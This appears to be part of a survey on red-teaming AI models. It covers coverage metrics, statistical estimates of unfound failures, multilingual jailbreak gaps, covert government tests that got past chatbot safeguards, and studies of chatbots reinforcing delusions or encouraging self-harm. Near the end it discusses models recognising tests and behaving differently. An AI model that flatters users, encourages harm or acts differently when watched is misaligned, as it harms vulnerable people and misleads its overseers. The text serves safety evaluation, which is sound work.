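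Assessing coverage for agents requires more dimensions, because an agent can cause the same harm in several ways. *SIRAJ* (2025), a method for testing agents, starts from a broad risk, such as leaking private information, and generates tests that vary the specific outcome (such as leaking a password), the source of the danger (the user or the agent's surroundings) and the sequence of actions. For example, an agent might leak bank details in an email or a social media post, and a tester who tried only email would miss the other route.

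### Automated searches for breadth

Programs can fill a grid faster than people, but they often repeat one successful trick with small changes. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search designed to avoid this. The search starts with prompts in six categories and uses a language model to vary the most promising ones. It discards variants that are too similar and keeps looking for successes in every category. With the same number of queries, it found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 12 for human experts and 23 for another attack program.

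Wei and colleagues report full category coverage, meaning that at least one attack succeeded in each of six categories. The categories include leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming on tests, but not weapons or self-harm, so a developer could achieve full coverage without sending a prompt about either.

Another drawback of this definition is that a category counts as covered only if an attack in it succeeds. If a model resisted every attack, the red-teaming's coverage would be zero, however thorough the search. A developer should therefore report the number of attempts in each category separately from the number of successes.

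*CART* (2026), another adaptive search, also found a higher failure rate than a fixed prompt set for every model with results from both. A program that searches for failures will find many, so this rate doesn't show how often users would see one. *CART* recommends using several judges or human reviewers before making broader claims about safety.

### Comparing test prompts with real requests

Researchers can compare test prompts with real user requests instead of listing categories. Kaur did this for AdvBench and HarmBench with two measures of similarity, using 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first measure compared wording, giving more weight to unusual words. The second compared meaning, which a language model represented as a list of numbers for each prompt. Prompts in the two test sets had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on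 the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055.

The test prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are much more like one another than like real queries. Kaur also concludes that the two sets cover a narrow and partly redundant region, but the evidence for redundancy is weaker. On two measures of the distance between whole collections, AdvBench was about as far from HarmBench (0.014 to 0.022) as the test sets were from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020).

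Kaur's comparison doesn't measure whether the test sets resemble real attacks, because the 9,089 queries are a sample of ordinary use. A set of attacks should differ from requests for recipes and homework help, and it could differ greatly while still closely matching what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

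Even with such a collection, similar wording would not reliably indicate similar risk. A similarity measure might score two paraphrases of a request as near-duplicates, although Angell and colleagues found that the harm rates of paraphrases can differ by several orders of magnitude. It might also score a set of prompts as varied because they cover many subjects, even if they all use the same trick.

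Similarity measures are more useful for finding repetition within a test set. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of adversarial prompts. One said that a public set with more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same actions in different words. Another had noticed that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially. Rewording a request tests whether a refusal depends on exact phrasing, but it doesn't test for new harms.

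### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many insect species live in a forest they can't search completely. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types". Ecologists can get some idea of how many species they missed from how often each one turned up in the sample. If nearly every species turned up many times, few are probably missing, but if many turned up only once, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all.

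*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this reasoning to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically sending it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an animal, and the kind of behaviour it triggers corresponds to a species. Red-teamers could treat successful attacks in the same way.

A red team might record 200 successful attacks and sort them into 40 kinds, 18 of which occurred only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next success will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of successes, which gives 18/200, or 9%. The reasoning is that 18 of the 200 successes are of a kind not found among the other 199, so a success picked at random from the 200 has a 9% chance of being new relative to the rest.

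Another formula, called Chao1, estimates how many kinds there are in all. With S kinds found in n successes, f₁ of them seen once and f₂ seen twice, the estimate is

S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁²/(2f₂)

In the example, this is 40 + 0.995 × 18, or about 58, so about 18 kinds remain unfound. Böhme explains that the result is best treated as a lower limit, because a sample contains little information about kinds that would hardly ever appear in it. A related formula predicts that another 200 successes would reveal about 11 more kinds and reduce the chance of a new one to about 3%. A team could use this forecast to decide whether to continue.

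These estimates can be quite inaccurate with only 200 successes. Böhme cites a result that puts the typical error of the Good–Turing estimate below about seven percentage points for a sample of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a much looser guarantee that the true value is within 36 points of the estimate with 95% confidence, however rare or common each kind is.

Researchers have used these methods on language models for other purposes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies Good–Turing to facts that appear only once in a model's training data. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how many theorems a model knows, because the plain version varies too much from sample to sample. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) proposes a correction for cases where Good–Turing is unreliable, and tests it by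 estimating how many different meanings a set of answers has missed. These studies don't show that the methods would count kinds of jailbreak accurately.

### Why red-teaming breaks the assumptions

The 9% in the example is the chance that the same team's next success will be new, not the share of users who will encounter a new failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, explain that the same calculation means different things depending on who produced the sample. If the reports come from a representative group of users, it estimates how many users will meet a fault that nobody has reported. The estimate, which they describe as an upper limit, is one only on average. When they simulated 50 reports of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples.

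The Good–Turing estimate depends on how many times each kind of jailbreak was found, so a list with one entry per fault is useless for calculating it. If a red team keeps only one example of each kind, every kind will appear exactly once, and the estimated chance that the next success is a new kind will be 100%. Teams that want to use the method have to record every success, including repeats.

Kinds of failure that the testers can't find are missing from the estimate too. Böhme compares this with a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. If everyone on the team writes only in English, the estimate of 58 leaves out failures that occur only in other languages.

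Good–Turing and Chao1 also assume that the chance of finding each kind stays the same throughout. Testers who learn from earlier results violate this assumption, as do fuzzers that build on inputs that worked. Böhme found that the estimates for one such fuzzer were still fairly accurate in long runs, since discoveries slowed down with time. But after ten minutes, when the fuzzer had exercised 70.5% of an image-processing program's code, it was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later and actually reached 83.3%. A red-teamer who has a new idea could cause a similar jump. The fuzzer also sent 973 million inputs in a week, so the accuracy of its long-run estimates is weak evidence that estimates from a few hundred hand-written attacks would be accurate.

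When testers copy each other's attacks, the estimated total number of kinds is too low. Suppose the testers in the example share their results, and colleagues repeat nine of the 18 attacks that had worked only once. The team now has 209 successes in the same 40 kinds, with nine seen once and 18 seen twice. The estimated chance of a new kind falls from 9% to 4.3%, and the estimated total falls from 58 to 42, although nobody has learned anything about the kinds not yet found. A bounty that pays only for new findings makes the estimated total too high, because participants avoid repeating known attacks and too many kinds appear only once.

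Developers can also estimate how many faults remain undiscovered by comparing the findings of two independent teams. Suppose one team finds 30 faults and another finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 faults, or 40%. If it found 40% of all faults, the total is 24/0.4, or 60. The two teams found 42 different faults between them, so 18 would remain.

This calculation assumes that one team finding a fault doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it. Teams with similar training will notice the same easy faults, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If another 60 faults appear only in Yoruba, two teams that write only in English will still estimate a total of 60. Teams with different specialities may find fewer faults in common, which raises the estimate. If the two teams had shared only three faults because one studied biology and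 the other studied fraud, the estimate would have been 240.

Evidence from ordinary software gives reason not to assume that few faults remain. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that someone else finds only about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year. It also treats it as an open question whether finding flaws eventually uses them up. Researchers found no clear sign of this in mature software, but they saw a decline in flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system, after years of audits. New versions of an assistant can introduce faults as well as remove them, so an estimate of the remaining faults applies only to the version that the teams attacked.

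Some testers stop when further tests no longer change the results. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), scores for AI therapists levelled off after an average of about ten simulated patients, and after 23 at most. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the therapists safe or rule out rare risks. An average can settle long before testers have seen every kind of failure, because one rare failure hardly changes it.

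### Held-out attacks and planted faults

Developers can test how well their safeguards work against unfamiliar attacks by keeping a whole family of attacks, such as those that use role-play, out of training and repairs. They then compare how often attacks from the held-out family and from familiar families succeed. If 25% of the held-out attacks succeeded but only 2% of the familiar ones did, the safeguards would probably be too specific to the familiar attacks, and other untested families would be a serious concern.

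Kaur recommends publishing this difference and proposes that independent bodies keep collections of held-out attacks under controlled access. Holding out each family in turn would show whether the result depends on which one is chosen. But somebody already knew about all of these families, so even a small difference doesn't guarantee that the assistant would resist a completely new kind of attack.

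Developers can estimate what share of faults testers find by planting a known number of faults themselves. Suppose a developer plants 20 faults in a test version of an assistant, and testers who don't know what they are find 15 of them along with 30 real faults. If the testers are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found 75% of the real faults, so there are 40 in all and 10 remain. If the real faults are harder to find and the testers have found only half of them, 30 remain.

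The number of planted faults can also affect the result. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave language models code files with a known number of vulnerabilities. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when there was one per file, 55% when there were three and 39% when there were nine. The study describes the models as "giving up" after finding a few. Human red-teamers might also stop looking once they have an easy jailbreak. If so, a developer who planted a single fault could overestimate how many real ones the team would find.

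Planted faults are informative only if they resemble the faults that worry the developer. *SoK* similarly argues that a system's scores on planted software vulnerabilities don't establish what it can do with real ones. Planted faults also can't include kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

### Harms that nobody put on the list

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a threat model was written to cover and the people who use the system. Gaikwad argues that public test sets reflect the teams that made them, who mostly work in English and assume American or British law and Western institutions. A program can search such a test set thoroughly without discovering that something is missing from it. Experiments in which programs beat human testers on a fixed test set therefore don't show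 that human testers are dispensable.

Gaikwad offers precedents from cryptography and medicine. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, poor deployment and human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds later found ways to recover a secret key from how long a calculation took or how much electricity it used, weaknesses that better mathematical attacks hadn't revealed.

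The US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. These cases show that a sound test can be misleading about people it left out, but they can't show how large the problem is for tests of AI assistants.

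To compare a language model's safety in English and other languages, Gaikwad machine-translated 100 English requests from HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and a smaller model judged the responses. Gaikwad excluded 25 requests about copyright because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba. The other 75 requests produced no unsafe responses in English. In the other five languages combined, 35 of 375 responses (9.3%) were unsafe, with between five and eight in each language.

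None of the 35 unsafe responses occurred in English. If language made no difference, this would happen less than 0.2% of the time, even allowing for every language having the same requests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Twenty-four of the 35 came from the 25 requests that included some background text. No native speaker checked the judge's decisions, and some of the difference between languages could come from bad translations or from the judge making more mistakes outside English. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and warns against relying on any single percentage.

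The experiment also tests only the part of the argument about languages left out of a test, because all the harms came from HarmBench's own list. An automated program found the failures in about two hours on a laptop once Gaikwad had told it which languages to use. Finding a harm that is missing from the list is a different task, and people who know the local setting seem better placed to do it.

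### What native speakers add

For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) assembled 400 harmful requests in English. They adapted 172 from existing test sets and wrote the other 228 (57%) themselves, because those sets didn't adequately cover harms specific to Nigeria. The new requests covered topics such as ethnic stereotypes and political misinformation on WhatsApp. They then translated all 400 into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and sent them to six models.

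Two native speakers of each language judged whether a response was harmful and, separately, whether it showed that the model had understood the request. They scored a sample of 2,160 responses, or about 120 for each model in each language. The table shows the results.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
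| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 28% | 48% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 92% | 12% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 72% | 23% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 8% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 8% | 28% | 87% |

Qwen3 32B understood only 8% of the requests in Yoruba, yet it would look like the safest model in that language if understanding were not measured. In Pidgin, where it understood 87%, it gave harmful responses more than twice as often as in English. The evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash is safe in Yoruba is much stronger, because it understood most requests and still rarely gave a harmful response. A cell in a coverage grid can therefore be full of harmless responses that provide almost no evidence of safety. A later version of Qwen3 32B that understands Yoruba better could be more dangerous.

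These results cast doubt on part of Gaikwad's experiment, which also used Llama 3.1 8B. Anyanwu and colleagues found that this model understood very little Yoruba and sometimes repeated the request. An automated judge could easily label a repeated harmful request as unsafe. Some of the seven Yoruba responses that Gaikwad counted as unsafe may therefore have been useless to an attacker.

GPT-4o Mini scored only 50% for understanding in English, which is hard to believe. It also refused 47% of the English requests, so the annotators may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. The six models tested are well behind today's best. Every request was a single message that stated its harmful aim openly, so the study measures ordinary refusals, not resistance to a skilled attacker. Each harm category mixed new and adapted requests, so the results by category don't show whether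 the new requests exposed failures that the adapted ones would have missed.

Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar case in Chinese, where the purpose-built test set JailBench revealed weaknesses that English sets had missed. Language and culture are hard to separate in such results. A practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues pointed out that a multilingual test isn't necessarily multicultural.

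Those interviews help explain how the gaps arise. All 22 practitioners had a background in computer science, 19 studied only single-turn attacks, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from other fields. Those who reused a test set usually adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. One practitioner chose mostly requests about illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another, building a test about social stigmas, kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

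Fifteen of the 22 practitioners interviewed were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about how large developers test their products. OpenAI, for example, had a nonprofit specialising in biological risks test GPT-6 Astra. But academic test sets matter beyond universities because other people reuse them. One practitioner, who had run contests to collect attacks, said you can "never say this is representative", because new attacks and risks keep appearing.

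A developer can at least update its list of risks when red-teaming finds something unexpected. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Nvidia's safety framework 10% on this point because the framework used red-teaming findings only for risks the company had specified in advance. The assessment recommends open-ended testing, with a new analysis of related risks whenever testers discover something unexpected.

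### Whether repairs after release close the gap

Developers might reply that they don't need to foresee every harm, because they can fix failures once users report them. Gaikwad accepts that this helps. In 2023 researchers reported that jailbreaks translating requests into other languages succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with 9.3% in the new experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but it is consistent with developers having learned from earlier failures.

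Gaikwad argues that repairs depend on who reports failures, in which language and to whom. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news in English, so they underrepresent harm to people whom English-language media rarely cover. Faster repairs would then mostly help the groups whose problems developers already hear about. Failures may also go unrepaired after they are reported. Researchers had documented the pulse oximeter's errors on dark skin by 2005, but manufacturers didn't fix them.

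This answer holds best for developers who rely on public reports. A company can also search its own conversation records for failures, including in languages that journalists never cover, but it needs filters and reviewers that work in those languages. Gaikwad wants the makers of test sets to state which languages, legal systems and settings they leave out, and wants regular funding for testers outside Western countries. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration's 1993 guideline made including women in drug trials a standing expectation, so it no longer depended on each company's goodwill.

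Gaikwad also names results that would count against the argument. One would be an automated attacker working from an English-centred list that found harms specific to other cultures as often as local testers do. Another would be evidence that developers learn of harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English. A developer could check this by recording how long each failure went on, in each language, before anyone at the company noticed it.

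## Evidence from assistants in use

People use a released assistant for their own purposes, through an interface that testers may never have tried. Some evidence of how it behaves then comes from outsiders who test the finished product without telling the developer, and some comes from records of real conversations. Both are closer to ordinary use than a laboratory test, but they cover few cases, and researchers rarely know how many other conversations went well.

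### Four covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios, one with an attacker who wanted to build a bomb that would cause mass casualties and the other with an attacker who wanted to damage the electrical grid. GAO randomly assigned two assistants to each scenario and identified them by letter in the published results, so readers can't tell which assistant did what.

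All four assistants' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. GAO got past them every time with what it calls common techniques. Each assistant took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that GAO judged feasible. Investigators ran the experiment only once with each assistant, as ABC News reported in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

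According to Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a commentary on the full report, the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from a US standards agency, a nonprofit research organisation and academic studies, which failed on all four assistants. They then improvised, basing each new message on the last reply, until they got what they wanted. Anyone who had stopped after the prewritten prompts would have reported no failures in any of the four assistants.

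The investigators planned to end each test when an assistant produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four tests produced such information. If the tests were independent and equally likely to succeed, the lower limit on their success rate is 47%, with 95% confidence. For any one assistant, with a single success, it is only 5%. The tests show that each product could fail in this way and suggest that such failures were not rare, but they can't be used to rank the products. The investigators were also only posing as novices, and real novices might not know the techniques or might give up sooner.

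GAO checked the plans more thoroughly than most red-teamers check a harmful response. According to Brinsa, investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations and found out whether buying the materials would trigger a report to the authorities. They didn't build a device, and they could not verify every step. GAO called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it, which doesn't mean the attack would succeed.

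According to the summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information wasn't new, but the assistants assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This time saving is the main harm GAO describes. To measure it properly, researchers would need a comparison group attempting the same task with an ordinary search engine.

OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy expectations. GAO nonetheless counted the campaign as a success. The two organisations may disagree about what counts as harmful, but their findings are compatible even if they agree, because an attacker can combine a few bad responses with many acceptable ones, and that may be enough for a plan. Reporting only the share of acceptable responses would make this campaign look like a good result for the developer's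 safeguards.

Because the investigators used ordinary accounts, their tests also covered the companies' monitoring of users, which most laboratory tests leave out. One company suspended the covert account, but only after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Suspending an account after the user has a plan doesn't take back the information, although it might still help if the company alerts the police in time.

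GAO ran its tests in the spring and released the findings on 18 November. ABC News reported that all four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. The results are therefore evidence about the spring versions, and only repeating the tests would show whether the changes worked.

An earlier covert test gave a much higher rate of harmful responses. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks. GMA's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses, including with advice on targets and weapons. This rate can't be compared with OpenAI's three responses in 325 because the requests and the criteria for a bad response differed.

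### The same model through two interfaces

Most researchers test assistants through an application programming interface (API), the connection that other companies' software uses. The API lets them send thousands of prompts automatically and control the settings. The public mostly uses a website or an app, where the developer may add a different system prompt, extra filters or a program that switches sensitive conversations to another model.

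In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They tried 14 opening messages on each model through each route, making 56 conversations. The messages covered subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, grand personal missions and homemade physics. A simulated user then continued each conversation for 20 turns. On the website, research assistants had to copy every message by hand. Two people graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as disagreeing with a false belief or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

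ChatGPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5's scores differed less, and its score was higher on the website. A researcher who used only the API would therefore have overestimated the improvement between the two models. The improvement was still clear on the website, where ChatGPT-4o's score was three times ChatGPT-5's, but even ChatGPT-5 averaged almost one instance of flattery per turn.

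OpenAI's documentation described the API versions as a way to evaluate the models behind the website, so Kirgis and colleagues assumed the models were the same. If so, the differences came from what OpenAI had added around the models. The exact ratios are uncertain because each group had only 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours). The large difference for ChatGPT-4o is more reliable because it appeared across types of conversation, whether humans or a model did the grading.

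Another audit shows why the assumption that an app and its API use the same model needs checking. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) ran 420 multi-turn attacks on four companies' products, in English and French. The attacks covered six kinds of harm listed in a Canadian bill on online safety, and 35% of them got the product to generate the harmful content in full. ChatGPT failed in 62% of attacks through the API and 38% through the app. However, the app mostly used a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and sometimes a more capable one, so the researchers could not tell whether the added safeguards or the change of model explained the app's lower failure rate.

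Gemini failed in 62% of attacks through the API and 67% through the app. With about 60 attacks on each, a five-point difference could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the app's safeguards helped. Meta AI's app failed in only 5%, because a filter blocked most of the requests before the model could answer. The audit rated the filter effective but blunt. Claude's smaller Haiku model failed in 2% of attacks through the API, without the extra protection of an app. These results support Steel and colleagues' argument that regulators should judge the product as people receive it, including the model it runs. A test through the API can make that product look safer or less safe than it is.

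### Changes after a test

A developer can also change a model without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from Spiral-Bench, an earlier project that had used the same 14 opening messages in mid-August. ChatGPT-5's score for bad behaviour was about ten times its score for good behaviour in August, but about a tenth of it in October.

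OpenAI probably changed the model or something around it. Differences between the two projects' procedures could also explain the different results, but this is less likely because ChatGPT-4o's scores were roughly the same in both months. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a company can deploy something very different the next day.

That goes too far, because a test of a dated version remains valid for that version, and a developer can repeat the test after every change. The API name they tested ended in "latest", so users should expect the model behind it to change, but the GPT-5 version they used as a judge had a date in its name. Outsiders testing the website have a harder problem because they may not know that anything has changed. They can still record the date of every conversation and repeat a few of them at regular intervals. In this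 case the change made the assistant safer, but an auditor who had tested only in October would not have known if a later update had reversed it.

### Conversations from people who were harmed

Simulated users can't show what happens to a real person over several months. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected complete chat records from 19 people for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. These people or their families said that using chatbots had caused them psychological harm. Some participants came through a survey, and others through a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The records contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Johnson and Huo's study of how undesirable replies follow one another drew on the same Stanford collection.

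Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer (about seven turns). The average was 82 messages, so a minority of conversations must have been very long. Each person had about 250 conversations on average. A test of a single conversation, however long, would miss anything that built up across them. One participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted that message into new conversations. People can therefore carry a harmful pattern from one chat to the next even if the product has no memory.

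A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories. Two researchers read every message it had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed the label for 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones, so relying on the automatic labels would have overstated the number of violent messages by more than half. Nobody read all the other messages, so the model may also have missed some that were suicidal or violent.

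After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, a third in one place and 17% in another. The 17% may be an error, since it matches the rate for discouraging violence. Either figure would be alarming in a product that refuses most direct requests for help with violence.

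In the records, some kinds of message are also linked to longer conversations. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, or that people already deeply involved may send more of them, but the records can't distinguish between these explanations.

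One of the 19 people died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. The chat record is direct evidence of what the person and the chatbot wrote, but it can't show whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. That also depends on the person's health, circumstances and relationships, most of which the record leaves out.

Court complaints call for the same caution because they contain one side's allegations. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations that included addiction, delusions and suicide. Earlier that year, the parents of a 16-year-old filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI's own system card revealed badly inadequate testing, and Kirgis and colleagues repeat that claim. A complaint becomes useful evidence about a product's behaviour when it includes a transcript that others can check, but a court still has to decide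 whether the company was responsible.

### What companies have said about long conversations

In an August 2025 statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges and could be less reliable in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training might degrade. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages over a long period, gives an answer that breaks the company's rules.

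OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem existed, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But OpenAI gave no failure rate and no number of turns. It also didn't separate a rising risk of failure at each turn from the greater number of chances to fail in a longer conversation. In website tests by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o fit OpenAI's description, as its suggestions of outside help peaked at turn 4 and then declined. ChatGPT-5's suggestions became more frequent and peaked near the end. The two models suggested help about equally often overall, so an average for the whole conversation would have hidden the difference.

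Microsoft had faced a similar problem in February 2023, when users of its new Bing chatbot published long conversations in which it became hostile or declared its love. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It began raising the limits within days. Microsoft also reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so testers who concentrated on typical sessions would have seen few conversations like the ones users published.

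The limit on session length was a crude safeguard, but Microsoft could use it without knowing why the chatbot failed. A limit reduces the number of failures per session whether the risk of failure rises during the session or stays constant. It is less effective if the user can start a new session and resume where the last one ended, as the person who pasted the same message into new chats did. These events involved a 2023 product, so they don't show how long current assistants stay safe.

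### Memory and the recognition of tests

Many assistants can now store information about a user and use it in later conversations. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't use this memory, so that one test wouldn't affect the next. This made the conversations easier to compare, but it excluded a feature that many real users have. The researchers suspect that memory makes an assistant more likely to reinforce delusions, and list it among the things they could not test.

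A model may also behave differently in tests than in use because it detects that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked how likely each one was to be a test. In a random pair of one test and one real transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher probability 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, and chance would be 50%. Both people and models recognised tests more easily when they involved an agent carrying out a task.

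That experiment asked the models directly whether they were being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model raised this possibility unprompted in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This figure probably underestimates how often the model recognised a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Both results concern models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at spotting tests.

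A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but if it does, the measured rate of harmful responses can be much lower than the rate in real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never responds harmfully to those, but responds harmfully to 10% of the rest. Its overall rate in testing would be 1%, while real users who sent the same requests without making them look like a test would get harmful responses 10% of the time. The bias would be small if the model recognised few tests or behaved the same way regardless.

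Hand-written attacks may be especially easy to recognise as tests if they copy famous prompts or ask for something few real users would want. GAO's investigators used ordinary accounts and invented identities, which gave them a better chance of escaping notice, though nobody measured whether they did. Real transcripts avoid this problem completely, which is one of the strongest reasons to study them.

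### Failures without a denominator

Moore and colleagues excluded records that showed no sign of delusions, so their study can't show how common delusional thinking is among users. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT. The study's 19 records are compatible with delusional thinking in one in a million of those users (800 people) or one in a thousand (800,000 people).

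The rates within those records have the same limitation. The chatbot encouraged self-harm after 9.9% of the suicidal messages from these people, but someone who received a helpful answer and felt better would have had no reason to join the study. The rate among all users who express suicidal thoughts could be much lower. It could also be higher for some groups, such as people who died without anyone finding their conversations.

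Records of attackers are selected differently. According to ABC News, authorities have said that gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, and Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Cases like the shootings come to light because an attack takes place, and cases like the missile attempt because a company notices the user. Neither source includes people who got harmful help but never acted on it, or attackers whom no company detected. An account of what attackers typed can show which safeguards they ran into and how they responded, but it can't give an attack success rate unless it also includes attempts that went unnoticed.

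Market pressure doesn't necessarily correct an assistant that harms its users. Steel and colleagues point out that an assistant that refuses too much loses customers, so its developer soon learns of the problem. But a person harmed by a chatbot may keep using it, and often nobody else finds out. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how many conversations are harmful.

Developers have most of the data that outsiders lack. They could draw a random sample of conversations, including some that no filter had flagged, and publish how many they reviewed, how many were harmful and how long the harmful ones lasted. Moore and colleagues also ask them to share anonymised records of borderline cases with researchers. Conversations about suicide or violence are rare, so a random sample would contain few of them. Developers would need to sample flagged conversations more heavily and correct for this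 in their estimates. Privacy limits what outsiders can see, but companies could still publish the totals.

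## The argument from red-teaming to a claim of safety

A developer that calls an assistant safe after red-teaming it needs an argument connecting the test results to what will happen after release. The argument has four premises:

1. The testers were at least as able and persistent as the attackers the assistant will face.
2. The system they tested is the one that people will use.
3. The harms they tested for include the ones that matter.
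4. The developer will catch failures that appear after release before they cause serious harm.

The conclusion is that the remaining risk is acceptable.

These premises describe the tests but not their results. Skilled testers might have attacked the right system, looked for the right harms and found the system easy to break. The developer therefore also has to estimate from the results how much risk remains, and state what level of risk would be too high.

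### Safety cases

In a safety case, an organisation sets out step by step why the evidence shows that its system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since used it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for addressing AI misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the knowledge or skill to help with the harm, so a jailbreak would give an attacker nothing dangerous. Once a model can help, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse, and red-teaming becomes essential evidence.

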